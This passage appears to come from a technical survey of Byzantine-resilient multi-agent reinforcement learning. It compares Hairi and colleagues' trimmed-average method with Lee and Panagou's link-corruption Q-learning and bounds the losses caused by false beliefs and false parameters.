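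A weaker goal is a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. Hairi and colleagues show that if there are *h* honest agents, no method can guarantee a positive weight for more than *h* − *f* of them. Suppose the rewards of agents 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 2 and 4. If agent 4 is Byzantine, the answer must lie between 1 and 2. If agent 1 is Byzantine, it must lie between 2 and 4. The two middle agents can't tell these cases apart, so they must answer 2. If agent 4 is the Byzantine one, this answer gives zero weight to the reward of agent 1, which is honest.

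State estimation can use redundancy because several sensors can measure the same drone. When rewards are private, each agent alone observes its own reward, so there is no redundancy unless the agents' rewards are similar.

Hairi and colleagues also propose a learning method that uses a trimmed average. They prove that honest agents come to agree if each uses a single parameter, but the value they agree on may keep changing. In a test with 40 parameters and ten agents, two of them malicious, the method did best overall. Under all three attacks, agents using Krum agreed closely with each other but on poor estimates, so agreement does not show that the team has learned the right values.

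### Exact learning when only the links are corrupt

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) gives a method by which the agents do reach the exact optimum, but against a weaker adversary. All the agents are honest, and the adversary can corrupt at most *F* links in each communication round. Each agent again sees the state and the action, but only its own cost.

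Each agent sends its value to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. A receiver accepts a value only if at least 3*F* + 1 copies agree. In the first round, *F* corrupt links can give false values to up to 2*F* agents, one at each end of each link. In the second round, *F* more links can corrupt copies on their way to the receiver, so at most 3*F* copies can be false. The sender and receiver need 6*F* + 1 neighbours in common, counting themselves, to ensure that at least 3*F* + 1 true copies arrive.

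A designer can check the network condition quickly, which isn't true of (2*F* + 1)-robustness, but the condition requires many links. The simulated network of ten agents had 42 of the 45 possible links so that it could withstand one corrupt link per round. The agents had to choose the lowest-cost pair of robots for each of six tasks, and they chose correctly every time. A method based on trimming chose the wrong pair for four of the tasks. Lee and Panagou explain that trimming discards honest values unevenly, so some agents' costs count for more than others'.

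A dishonest agent would defeat this check by sending the same false value over all its links, since the copies would then agree.

### Why each channel needs its own defence

The work on dishonest agents and links assumes away the problem that belief sharing solves, and the work on belief sharing assumes away dishonesty.

| Work | What each agent observes | What may be false | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
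| Kayaalp and colleagues | Noisy observations, own reward, neighbours' actions | Nothing | Bounded gap to central training |
| Zhaikhan and colleagues | Noisy observations, own reward | Nothing | Finite gap to learning with the true state, if it changes slowly |
| Xie and colleagues | True state and action, own cost | Messages from *F* neighbours | Values within Δ of the honest optimum |
| Figura and colleagues | True state and all actions, own reward | Messages and actions of *H* neighbours | Policy near a local optimum |
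| Hairi and colleagues | True state, own reward | Messages from *f* agents | Agreement, with one parameter |
| Lee and Panagou | True state and action, own cost | Messages on *F* links per round | Exact optimum |

The earlier bound can be extended to cover errors in both beliefs and parameters. If the agent's belief is wrong by *d* and its action values are each wrong by up to *e*, it misjudges any action by at most *Rd* + *e*, so its loss is at most 2*Rd* + 2*e*. Perfect parameters remove only the 2*e* term, and perfect beliefs remove only the 2*Rd* term. An agent that knows how to respond to a drone on the left will still aim right if a liar has convinced it that the drone is there. Even if it knows where the drone is, it will aim at the wrong cell if false parameters make that look more rewarding.

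During training, false beliefs can also corrupt the parameters even if no agent sends a false parameter. Suppose state A gives a reward of 10 and state B gives 0, and a liar makes every honest agent mistake A for B and B for A. The honest agents credit the 10 to B and tell each other that B is the better state. Trimming does not help, because the honest majority is wrong. If the liar then leaves, the agents' beliefs become correct, but the agents still prefer B until they relearn the values.

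A team could trim both beliefs and parameters, but none of these papers proves that the combination works. The existing defences for beliefs don't directly apply, because the trimmed min-rule assumes a fixed state and the trimmed observers need a linear system. An agent using the min-rule would be slow to reconsider a state it had ruled out. The team would also need enough honest agents that can tell each pair of states apart, and a network robust enough for trimming the parameters.
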